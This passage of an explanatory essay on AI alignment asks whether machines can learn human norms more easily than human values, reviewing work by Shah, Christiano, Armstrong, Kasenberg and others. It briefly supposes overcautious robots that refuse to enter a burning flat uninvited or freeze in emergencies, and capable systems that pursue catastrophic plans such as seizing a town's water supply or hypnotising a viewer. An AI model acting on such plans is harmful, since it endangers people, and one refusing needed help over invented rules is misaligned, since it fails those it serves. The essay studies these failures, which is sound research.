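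Christiano imagined an oracle that could label any course of behaviour as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computing power and unlimited questions to the oracle, designers could search every possible environment in advance for catastrophic behaviour, train the system out of whatever they found, and repeat until nothing was left. Shah doubted that anyone could show that a realistic version of this search had found everything, and a single missed failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

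The oracle also has to be a good judge. *Learning with catastrophes* says that a human may be able to judge weak systems, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a person. For example, a video could seem like an ordinary explanation to everyone who checked it but use a colour scheme that hypnotises one particular viewer. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. This is a difficulty for norm following because norms are made up of the judgments of ordinary people, who may not recognise the harm.

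Norms have one advantage as a source of such judgments. Shah pointed out that if the oracle looks only at outcomes, no system can always pass, since some environments produce the catastrophe whatever the system does. The oracle has to consider whether it was knowable that the system's actions would cause something bad. Norms already work roughly this way. People blame a driver who runs a red light even if nobody gets hurt, and they usually don't blame a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. Shah thought the standard sounded very much like corrigibility, so the advantage may not be unique to norms.

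### Penalties for impact and milder searches

Shah objected that impact measures and mild optimisation, both ways of limiting what a system does, define what not to do instead of learning it.

The reader who objected to the word "define" accepted it for Stuart Armstrong's early work on impact, where a machine was in effect told to leave certain variables alone. More recent methods are different. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an action according to how much it changes the machine's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking into a bank would give the machine money, which is useful for almost any goal, so the penalty is large even though nobody has written a rule about banks. The reader thought that if this counts as defining what not to do, then norm learning does too, because somebody has to define how the machine learns the norms. Mild optimisation seemed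 to fit Shah's description even less, since it concerns how hard a machine searches for an outstanding plan.

Shah wanted to argue that whatever a machine doesn't learn must come from the researchers' brains rather than from experience of the world, but he admitted that this was "not exactly right".

The two methods can respond to different things. An impact penalty would probably treat a sacred vase and a cheap one alike, since breaking either has the same effect on what the machine can do later. A machine that had learned the local norms would treat them differently. In the case of the town's water supply, the impact penalty may be more reliable, because it would penalize the gain in power even if nobody in the town had ever considered such a plan. A learned norm might not cover that case.

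This suggests using both the norm and an impact penalty. Suppose the penalty blocks nine out of ten of the catastrophic plans that the norm misses, and its errors are also independent. Each of the ten catastrophic plans then has a 0.1% chance of getting through instead of 1%, and the chance that the search finds at least one that gets through falls from 9.6% to about 1%. The errors might not be independent, though, because a plan strange enough to get past the norm might also get past the penalty.

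Mild optimisation changes how the robot searches for a plan. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a version of this idea, picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the best. Suppose the robot picks from the top tenth of the plans its norm permits, which is 999 plans, and that this tenth includes every catastrophic plan the norm failed to exclude. There are 0.1 such plans on average, so the robot picks a catastrophic plan about once in 10,000 times. This risk is ten times higher than if it picked at random from all the permitted plans, but nearly a thousand times lower than if it took the highest-scoring one. The robot also usually gives up the best harmless plan. If 1,000 of the original plans were catastrophic, the robot would still pick one about once in 90 times.

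Mild optimisation therefore protects the freedom that makes norms useful. A machine that follows norms but searches the permitted plans as hard as it can loses much of their benefit. Norm following and mild optimisation seem to depend on each other, though Shah presented them mainly as alternatives.

### The cost to useful novelty

Designers could block more catastrophic plans by making the norm forbid anything unfamiliar, but it would then also forbid many good plans. One of Shah's readers gave the example of a robot that sees a fire in a flat where someone needs help, but won't go in because nobody has invited it. Shah replied that written norms have many such edge cases if a machine takes them literally, so they are only a starting point.

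Shah also worried that norm-following systems would be uncompetitive. If norms restrict a system too much, it will come up with fewer new ideas than a system that simply pursues a goal, and developers may prefer the goal-pursuing system. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert players. Shah thought AlphaGo probably would not have played that move if DeepMind had trained it to follow human norms for Go.

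Google DeepMind (2017) described another such move in a traditional corner sequence called the "Magic Sword", where AlphaGo often gave up access to the outside in return for territory. Most players would not have considered this, because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Human players seem to have gained from seeing new possibilities. According to Scientific American, Shin and colleagues studied up to 60 moves from each game and recorded when the first new move appeared. After 2017, most of these new moves came by move 35. The quality of human decisions had stayed fairly uniform until AI began to beat the champions.

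But the Go example is about a habit rather than a norm. AlphaGo's 37th move departed from what good players usually did, but it was within the rules, and nobody would have punished a human for playing it. A machine that had learned the norms of Go in the strict sense, such as taking turns and not moving the opponent's stones, could have played the same move. So the example counts only against a machine that treats everything unusual as forbidden.

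Such a machine may be hard to avoid, though. If nobody ever does something, an observer can't easily tell whether people forbid it, think it a bad idea or have never thought of it. AlphaGo could try an unusual move to see if it worked, since a bad one would only have lost a game, but a machine that manages a power grid can't try a strange plan to see whether people object. It could describe the plan and let people decide, which would suit Shah's hope that they remain in charge. That would slow the machine down, and it would help only when people understand the plan well enough to recognise the danger.

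## Why norms might be easier to learn than values

Norms can protect people from a machine only if it has learned them correctly. Shah argued that learning norms must be possible because people learn those of their society, whereas they don't even know their own values. He also expected researchers to find it easier to check a machine's progress in learning norms than in learning values. One of his readers added that norms have already reconciled many people's wishes, so the machine would not have to.

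### How children learn norms

Before they can talk, babies seem to expect groups to reward conformity. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found that they were surprised when a group excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else, or included someone who had behaved differently.

By the age of three, children enforce norms themselves, and some treat an action that an adult has just made up as the right way to do something. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult took junk out of a trash bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pulling a piece of bark towards herself with a branch. A puppet then moved the bark in a different way. Each child saw four such tasks, and corrected the puppet in an average of 0.81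 of them when the adult had acted on purpose but without addressing the child. The average was 0.94 when she had shown the child the action directly, and only 0.19 when she seemed to have done it by accident. Most of the puppet's actions went uncorrected, perhaps because some children were shy.

Norms also seem to influence children more than other people's wishes do. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children gave up their own choice of item more often when someone presented another item as the conventional one than when that person only said they liked it. This happened even when the other person was a child, so the children were not just obeying adults. Children can also pick up norms quickly. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior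 in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found that a brief exposure to a new place was enough for children to infer how people there treated one another and to change their own behaviour.

Children even copy steps that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces the discovery to an experiment in which 3- and 4-year-olds learned to get a reward from a transparent puzzle box. Human children and adults often keep the useless steps, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop them. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a 3-year-old who, after a demonstration, twisted a useless pin 161 times.

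Children seem to copy such steps for reasons other than a mistaken belief that the steps work. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* found that 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and that those who copied one later rated it as more irrational than the other children did. But the explanation may not be purely social. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and interpreted this as consistent with a habit of copying everything first and dropping the useless parts later.

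Either way, this habit is useful for learning norms. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes the view that indiscriminate copying lets children quickly acquire conventions and rituals that have no visible purpose and would be hard to discover alone. A machine that infers people's goals and then pursues them efficiently is more like the chimpanzee. It would open the box sooner, but it might not bow to a host or clink glasses before drinking.

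### A learner without human instincts

How far the children's success carries over to a machine depends on what makes children good at learning norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes an influential theory that people inherit mental machinery specialised for detecting norms, working out what they require, and motivating people to follow them and punish those who don't. If the theory is right, the children's success shows only that a learner with this machinery can learn norms, and engineers might have to build something similar into a machine.

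Heyes argues instead that people learn norms partly through general processes shared with many animals. They also reason about norms explicitly, an ability she thinks children develop through social interaction. As evidence, she cites brain studies in which people judged faces or music and then heard whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as money would, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment, as an electric shock would. This is encouraging for AI, since learning from reward is a standard way to train machines. Language models are a partial test of the idea, because they learn about norms from human writing through general learning methods.

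But Heyes offers her account as a framework for testing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) treats the question of innateness as open. Even if Heyes is right, a machine would lack much of what a child has. She points out that adults constantly reveal their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks, without meaning to teach. Some of the modelling she cites in favour of general learning also assumes that people inherit the concepts of agent, intention and cause. In the experiment with the junk, the adult made the same movement in every condition, and the children's response depended on whether she seemed to mean it, so a machine that recorded only the movement would have missed the difference.

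### Checking what a machine has learned

People follow norms in public and react when others break them, so researchers can collect examples and score a machine against them. If everyone in an office agrees that nobody may take another person's lunch, and they all react accordingly, that makes it the norm there, so they can't all be wrong about it. But they could all be mistaken about what is good for them, so even unanimous answers would not give researchers a reliable standard for scoring a test of values.

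People's answers about their values also change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. In another study, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that formally defining what counts as a reasonable account of someone's values would probably solve the problem of inferring them. Researchers therefore can't write a test for success before building a system to pass it, as they often do elsewhere in AI.

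Tests of norms have difficulties too. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes a study that asked people which norms apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Agreement was 94% on the most common norm but only 21% on the eighth. These figures may understate agreement, since people may recognise a norm they didn't think of. Still, they suggest that a test would be most reliable for a small core of norms. Individuals can also be wrong about how many others follow a norm, so researchers would need to ask many people.

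Other norms are hard to put into words, and Heyes gives the example of how much eye contact is appropriate with a superior. Researchers could test a machine on this by watching how people react to it, though more slowly than by marking written answers. One of Shah's readers suggested starting with written laws and asking lawyers about the unwritten rules. This would give a machine many clear cases, but would probably teach it little about norms like eye contact.

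### What people have already settled

A machine that learned everyone's values separately would still have to combine them. Suppose three flatmates disagree about what to do with a spare room:

| Flatmate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | study | gym | guest room |
| Ben | gym | guest room | study |
| Cara | guest room | study | gym |

Two of the three flatmates prefer a study to a gym, two prefer a gym to a guest room, and two prefer a guest room to a study. Whatever the machine chooses, a majority would rather have something else, and knowing the flatmates better wouldn't help. But if they already handle such disagreements with a norm that nobody changes a shared room without everyone's consent, the machine can learn that norm and leave the room alone.

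Not every norm is a bargain, though. The experiment with the junk suggests that a norm can begin when people see someone do something and assume that it is the proper way, even if nobody's interests played a part. *The emergence of human prosociality* also points out that following a norm does not show whether people are committed to it or only want to avoid sanctions. A machine that sees everyone comply may be observing a rule that the group agreed on, or one that half the group hates but is afraid to break.

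Where people did bargain, some had more power than others. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, cite work showing that social groups quickly form hierarchies of power and influence. According to Heyes, most societies have norms against killing and assault but vary widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially towards women and outsiders. Norms also affect some people who had no part in making them. The flatmates may all be happy with loud music at midnight, but the family downstairs is not.

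A machine that learns norms can avoid the problem of combining people's values, but only by accepting how people have already combined them. This makes its task easier but doesn't make the result fair. Someone also has to decide which group's norms the machine should learn, and groups disagree about this just as individuals do.

### Why behaviour fits any values

The problem of separating people's values from their mistakes is worse than it first appears. Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a simple version of it to Shah. Applied to someone who cleans a house, it gives two explanations:

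wants clean rooms + always picks the best action → cleans the rooms

wants dirty rooms + always picks the worst action → cleans the rooms

The second explanation is absurd, but nothing in the cleaner's behaviour rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version. They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. The result holds even if the machine can already predict what the person would do in every situation.

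Armstrong had illustrated the difficulty in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* with a program that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, and then presses another. Even someone who knows all of the program's code can't tell whether it always preferred the first button and the outsider overrode that preference, as brain surgery might, or whether it always preferred the second and the outsider freed it to press that one.

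Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Three of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, and that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. Each adds very little length to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation adds much more, because it must state how large each human bias is. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for the same goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

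Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Their argument is stronger for the cleaner's two explanations. Reversing both the wants and the planner barely lengthens the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

One reader thought common sense would fix this. He argued that if he picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, that seems enough to reject the absurd explanations. Armstrong replied that each such judgment rules out some explanations but leaves a great many others, and that nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail. He did not think the task was hopeless. He and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share assumptions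 that a machine could perhaps use too.

Shah's own experiments, which he described to Filan, suggest that value learning is possible with the right assumptions, but that observation alone can't supply them. He trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's wants and biases together. With no further assumptions, a machine that pursued the learned wants got about zero reward on average. The method worked reasonably well when Shah first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust to the person's mistakes.

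### What norm inference avoids

A machine that infers norms can mostly ignore people's reasons for following them. One person in an office may leave other people's lunches in the fridge out of kindness, another for fear of an argument, and a third because she dislikes the food. The machine doesn't need to distinguish these motives. If it could predict how everyone would behave and react in every situation, it would have little left to learn about the norm, because a norm largely consists of such behaviour and reactions. Those predictions still wouldn't determine people's values, which is probably the best reason to think that norms are easier to learn.

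The machine can't ignore people's mistakes altogether. Colleagues may snub someone because they wrongly believe he took someone else's lunch, and the machine has to infer that the norm forbids taking lunches rather than looking guilty. But groups often state what the offence was, and they may apologise when they learn he didn't do it.

It can be hard to tell a common habit from an enforced rule. In an example from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, many people at a beach on a hot day eat ice cream, and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. An observer might notice that people queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways, or that they queue even though they would rather not wait. The best evidence is that others complain when someone jumps the queue.

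People confuse habits with rules too. Heyes describes a study in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said this wasn't allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, as more justifiable when they thought it was common. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that young children gave more weight to what a group did than to a disapproving reaction. A machine that learned from people's judgments would probably pick up some of this confusion.

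A machine that mistakes a habit for a rule becomes needlessly cautious, but the opposite mistake may lead it to do something terrible. For example, it might conclude that people don't take over the town's water supply because they don't want to, and miss that doing so is forbidden. Observation helps least with this kind of mistake, because a machine may hardly ever see anyone break the most important prohibitions.

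People learn the norms of ordinary life, but their success is limited evidence for machines because nobody has had to classify every strange plan that a very capable machine might find. People also work out what their friends want, which suggests that narrow value learning is possible too. The arguments give good reason to expect that a machine could learn ordinary norms more easily than values fit to maximise without supervision, but not that it would obey those norms or that obeying them would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

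## How a machine can infer norms from what people do

Suppose a warehouse has a zone marked off with yellow tape, and a robot has to work out whether there is a norm to keep out of it. Before it watches anyone, the robot gives this norm a probability of 10%. It expects workers to avoid the zone 95% of the time if the norm exists. If there is no norm, it expects 50%, because the zone lies on one of two equally convenient routes.

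Bayes' rule says how much each observation should change the robot's belief:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation with the norm ÷ probability without it)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Each worker who avoids the zone multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. After four workers the odds are 0.111 × 1.9^4 = 1.45, which is a probability of about 59%.

A fifth worker then walks through the zone. This is a tenth as likely with the norm as without it, so the robot's belief drops to 13%. But a supervisor reprimands her. If supervisors punish 80% of entries when the norm exists and 1% when it doesn't, the reprimand multiplies the odds by 80.

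| What the robot sees | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| One worker avoids the zone | 1.9 | 17% |
| Three more avoid it | 1.9 each time | 59% |
| A fifth worker enters | 0.1 | 13% |
| A supervisor punishes her | 80 | 92% |

The entry and the punishment together multiply the odds by 8, which is slightly more than the effect of three further avoidances. If the supervisor had watched her and done nothing, the robot's belief would have fallen to about 3%.

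The robot has to get its probabilities from somewhere, and the 50% is especially important. To learn a norm from people's behaviour, a machine needs some idea of what they would do if the norm did not exist. If the zone were in a corner that nobody had any reason to visit, workers might avoid it 95% of the time even without a norm. Each avoidance would then multiply the odds by 1, and the robot could watch for years without learning whether there was a norm.

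### Clues in the surroundings

Sometimes a machine can learn what people care about from the state of a room, without watching anyone in it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room herself and the vase is still whole, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

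The robot doesn't know what Alice did before it arrived. It therefore considers every past that could have led to the room as it now is, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s

Here s is the state in which the robot finds the room, and θ is a guess at what Alice cares about. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the θ that makes s most likely. It assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, but nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest.

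For example, suppose there are three equally short routes across the room and one goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route a third of the time. After two crossings, there are four possible pasts that leave the vase intact, each with a probability of 1/9, for a total of 44%. If she does care, and takes the route through the vase only 5% of the time, the same four pasts add up to 90%. After ten crossings, there are 1,024 such pasts, which add up to 1.7% if she doesn't care and 60% if she does. An intact vase is then about 35 times as likely if Alice cares about it.

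Shah and his colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the reward left out something that mattered. They compared it with a robot that only followed this reward and with two robots that also tried to limit their impact. One of these was penalized for changing any feature of the room, and the other for making situations impossible to reach again.

| Test | Reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
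|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break a vase on the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Don't break a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Don't break a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

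The robot that was penalized for any change broke the toy train to keep it in the same place. The algorithm did better because it could tell which changes Alice would welcome. Since one battery was missing and the train was still running, it inferred that she wanted the train to run, and used the other battery to power it.

The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider pasts in which she could easily have broken it.

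The robot must also assume how long Alice has been in the room. When it overestimated this time, it still learned what not to do, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it became worse at picking apples, because it inferred that someone who had picked only two in a hundred steps didn't want them very much. This gives some support to Rohin Shah's idea that learning what not to do is a separate problem from learning what to do, though only in very simple worlds.

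The method learns what Alice wants, which may not be a norm. The intact vase is evidence that she cares about it, but doesn't show whether anyone else would object if she broke it. The robot also needs to know exactly how its world works, and the designers have to list the features that might matter. The method also misses things that people want but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. This limitation hardly matters for a household robot, but it might for a much more capable system.

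A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), simulated backwards from the observed state instead of listing every possible past. Its method performed fairly well on simulated physical tasks after learning from a small number of states, but according to the paper, such evidence can't completely replace other information about the reward.

### Detours and hidden constraints

If a machine already knows what people are trying to achieve, it can infer norms from the ways of achieving it that they avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and look for the prohibitions that best explain why people don't maximize it. This produces a list of constraints separate from the reward, and that separation may help to limit catastrophic errors.

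Suppose students can get from a gate to a library by crossing a lawn in two minutes, taking a three-minute path or taking a four-minute path. Scobee and Sastry's model makes the probability of a route proportional to e^(reward). If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the model predicts that 67% of students will cross the lawn, 24% will take the three-minute path and 9% will take the four-minute path.

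Now suppose a machine watches ten students and none of them crosses the lawn. A ban on crossing the lawn would rule out two thirds of the behaviour the model predicted without ruling out anything the students did. Adding the ban to the model makes each of the ten walks about three times as likely, and all ten together about 57,000 times as likely. If one student took the four-minute path, the machine can't conclude that the path is forbidden. The algorithm picks the constraint that rules out the largest share of the predicted behaviour without contradicting any observation, updates its predictions, and then looks for another constraint.

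Without a limit, the best explanation would be that anything nobody did is forbidden, so students may walk only where these ten walked. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time and stop when the next one would hardly improve the predictions.

In a simulated grid with 100 journeys, the algorithm found constraints of several kinds but missed a ban on one diagonal move. The move was so unhelpful that nobody would have made it. Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks across the empty floor, and the algorithm then inferred something in the middle. It also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

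The algorithm's main weakness for learning norms is that it requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one student in a thousand crosses the lawn, it can no longer infer a ban on crossing. This requirement makes sense for an obstacle that people can't walk through, but people do break norms. The warehouse robot handled this better, because a single entry lowered the probability it assigned to the norm without ruling the norm out. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the requirement in later work.

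The method also doesn't distinguish norms from other reasons for a detour. People walk round both puddles and flower beds, but a robot on wheels need only avoid the flower beds. In Scobee and Sastry's example of a car, the speed limit and the engine's limited power are both constraints. A much more powerful machine would need to distinguish the two kinds, because it could do many things that people don't do simply because they can't.

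Later researchers mostly extended the method to harder physical settings. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on Scobee and Sastry's formulation, and its title is now the usual name for the problem. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), McPherson, Stocking and Sastry dealt with actions whose results are uncertain. They estimated a person's tolerance for risk along with the constraints, since someone who keeps well away from a cliff may just be cautious. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximated continuous movement with a grid and tested this on a simulated pendulum. These extensions make the method more useful for robots, but they don't help it distinguish things people avoid because of a norm, such as walking on a flower bed, from things they avoid for other reasons, such as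 stepping in a puddle.

### Norms that depend on the past

A ladder in someone's shed looks the same whether a neighbour lent it or the shed's owner stole it, so a reward that depends only on the present state of the world is the same in both cases. Whether the owner broke the norm against stealing depends on how the ladder got there.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, illustrated this with a robot that looks after a sick person. The person occasionally signals consent to care or withdraws it, and the robot should follow the most recent signal. The robot's state recorded any signal the person was giving at that moment and whether the robot had just given care, but not earlier signals. The researchers generated correct behaviour, applied inverse reinforcement learning to it, and had a robot follow the learned reward. In 500 trials, the robot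 did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time.

This is about what one would expect, because the person's next signal doesn't depend on what the robot does. Giving care leads to the same possible next states, with the same probabilities, whether or not the person has consented. If the reward depends only on the next state, the robot does best either by always giving care or by never giving it, and both are wrong about half the time.

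The example is weaker evidence against rewards in general. A reward that applied to pairs of states and actions could teach the robot to obey each new signal and otherwise repeat its last action, which satisfies the norm once the person has given a first signal. But this works only because the robot's last action happens to reveal what the person last wanted. If the robot also had to fetch the post between two rounds of care, its last action would no longer reveal this.

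Designers could add the person's current wish to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know in advance which past events matter, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire past wouldn't work for a simple learner, because no state would occur twice. They accept that a neural network with a memory might learn what to remember, though people would find it harder to inspect. Their reply is weaker today because language models routinely take in long records of earlier events.

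Their alternative is to infer an explicit rule in linear temporal logic, which adds a few terms about time to ordinary logic. G means "now and always", F means "now or at some later time", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The care robot's norm is roughly that once a person consents, the robot gives care until the person withdraws consent, then gives none until the person consents again. A program can work out from each candidate rule what the robot would have to remember in order to follow it.

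*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had already described how to search for such rules. Its method uses a violation cost, the smallest number of moments one would have to delete from a record for the rest to obey the rule, with later moments counting for less. Suppose the rule is to keep a door shut, and someone leaves it open at one moment out of ten. Ignoring the discount for later moments, the cost is 1. A person who opened and shut the door at random would have a cost of about 5. The algorithm looks for rules with a low cost for the observed behaviour and a high cost for random behaviour. A rule that nobody could break has zero cost for both, so it doesn't help explain the observed behaviour.

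The algorithm also selects for short formulas. It keeps a population of 100, recombines and alters them for 50 generations, and returns those for which no other formula is both shorter and better at explaining the behaviour.

Kasenberg and Scheutz first tried this on an agent that tried to be in a good state but succeeded in only 1% of its attempts. When they scored rules by what happened, 18 of 20 runs returned a rule that nothing could satisfy, but all 20 runs found the right rule when they scored by what the agent was trying to do. The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet made a similar distinction when they considered whether the adult had meant her action.

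In another test, a cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The algorithm never settled on this rule and instead favoured "the room is always clean", which is shorter and would have produced the same behaviour. The two rules could lead to different behaviour in other settings, for example if the robot could clean the room by some other means. The world had only 77 states, but a run that scored rules by the robot's actions took about nine hours.

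This slowness also weakens the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning. The care experiment showed that a reward function failed, but Kasenberg and his co-workers did not show their own algorithm recovering the norm. They wrote that it could do so in principle, but would take a long time. They did test it on agents following random rewards in a small grid, and in many cases the inferred rules led to nearly as much reward as the agents had obtained.

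Later work has tried to make the search more practical. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) estimates the probability of each candidate formula by sampling, so designers can set the running time. Kasenberg and Scheutz had suggested that a machine might also pose new problems and ask for demonstrations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a related approach in which the learner asks questions that distinguish between candidate formulas.

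### Norms that a group shares

A machine could learn about one person's habits or wishes from the vase, the lawn and the consent signals, but to learn a norm it has to find out what people expect of each other. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that an ordinary reward function would mix these expectations with individual preferences.

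In one experiment, 80 people named the norms in pictures of eight everyday places. Of the most commonly named prescriptions, 87.5% appeared in only one place, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. A machine that has learned the norms of a library may therefore be able to reuse more of the prohibitions than the prescriptions in a restaurant. But prohibitions came to mind less easily. People named about one and a half fewer prohibitions than prescriptions for each place, and in a second experiment they took longer to recognise prohibitions.

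Malle and colleagues think that learning by observation alone is misleading. They propose asking the community for an initial set of norms, then having an AI suggest actions in various situations while people tell it which are acceptable. This is slower than watching, but it can cover prohibitions that nobody breaks, as long as someone thinks to ask about them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied learning from a group's behaviour. Their agents gather apples in a simulated world with a river that slowly becomes polluted, and the apples grow back more slowly as the pollution gets worse. Some agents are farmers, some are cleaners, and each has its own territory.

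A prohibition in this world consists of an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For instance, if the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Because obligations have deadlines, they can depend on what happened earlier.

A new agent starts with a low probability for each possible norm and updates it after every step:

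new belief in a norm ∝ old belief × probability of what the others did if this norm held

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". This is the same calculation as in the warehouse, except that the learner works out the probabilities by planning. It estimates how valuable each action would be to the other agents if they were following the norm, and gives more valuable actions a higher probability. An agent walking past ripe apples on someone else's land is strong evidence of a norm, since the agent would otherwise have wanted them. The learner needs a fairly accurate model of the world and of the other agents to make these predictions.

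Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the problem in two ways. The learner assumes that everyone else follows the same norms and already knows them, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes. It also considers each norm separately, as if no other norm existed, because the 68 possible norms would otherwise give it 2^68 combinations to compare.

In one experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of these norms on average, where finding a norm meant giving it a probability of at least 95%. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the learner inferred were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

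The learner inferred some of the imaginary norms because it considered each norm separately. A rule about pollution above 30% and one about pollution above 40% often predict the same behaviour, so it accepted both. In other cases it mistook a fact about the world for a rule. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move while pollution was above 55% and concluded that moving was then forbidden. A robot with this belief would stand still in an emergency, when someone needed to clean the river.

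The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but a farmer often had to chase the cleaner to do so and sometimes failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this obligation a probability of only about 40%. It could not distinguish an agent that was trying to follow a norm from one that had no such norm, a distinction that had made a large difference in Kasenberg and Scheutz's test.

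When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones that had to learn the norms again, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but obligations often disappeared even with lifespans of 600. New agents could learn a general prohibition from everyone's behaviour, while a young cleaner could learn its duties only from the one older cleaner. The agents also kept changing which uncertain norms they followed, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. This seems to favour Shah's emphasis on what not to do, but the result depends partly on how many agents each norm applied to.

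The agents in these experiments never punished each other. They followed norms because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a penalty for breaking any norm an agent believed in. In one experiment, three learners started with no established norms and came to agree on some, but many of these served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that sanctions could be added to the model, giving agents evidence of a norm as well as a reason to follow it.

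Shah had suggested formalizing the problem of norm following as ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never worked with, without any agreement beforehand. The newcomer among the apple-gatherers is in much the same position, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their account of how norms emerge builds on models of ad hoc cooperation.

The formulation is useful because it lets researchers measure how well the group does after the newcomer arrives. It also requires the machine to adapt to people who won't change everything to suit it. But teammates usually want the same thing, while norms also have to work among people who want different things. And if the team's score is the only measure, a newcomer could do well by breaking a norm whenever this helped the team. A test of norm following would have to count such violations separately.

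### Pedestrians and drivers

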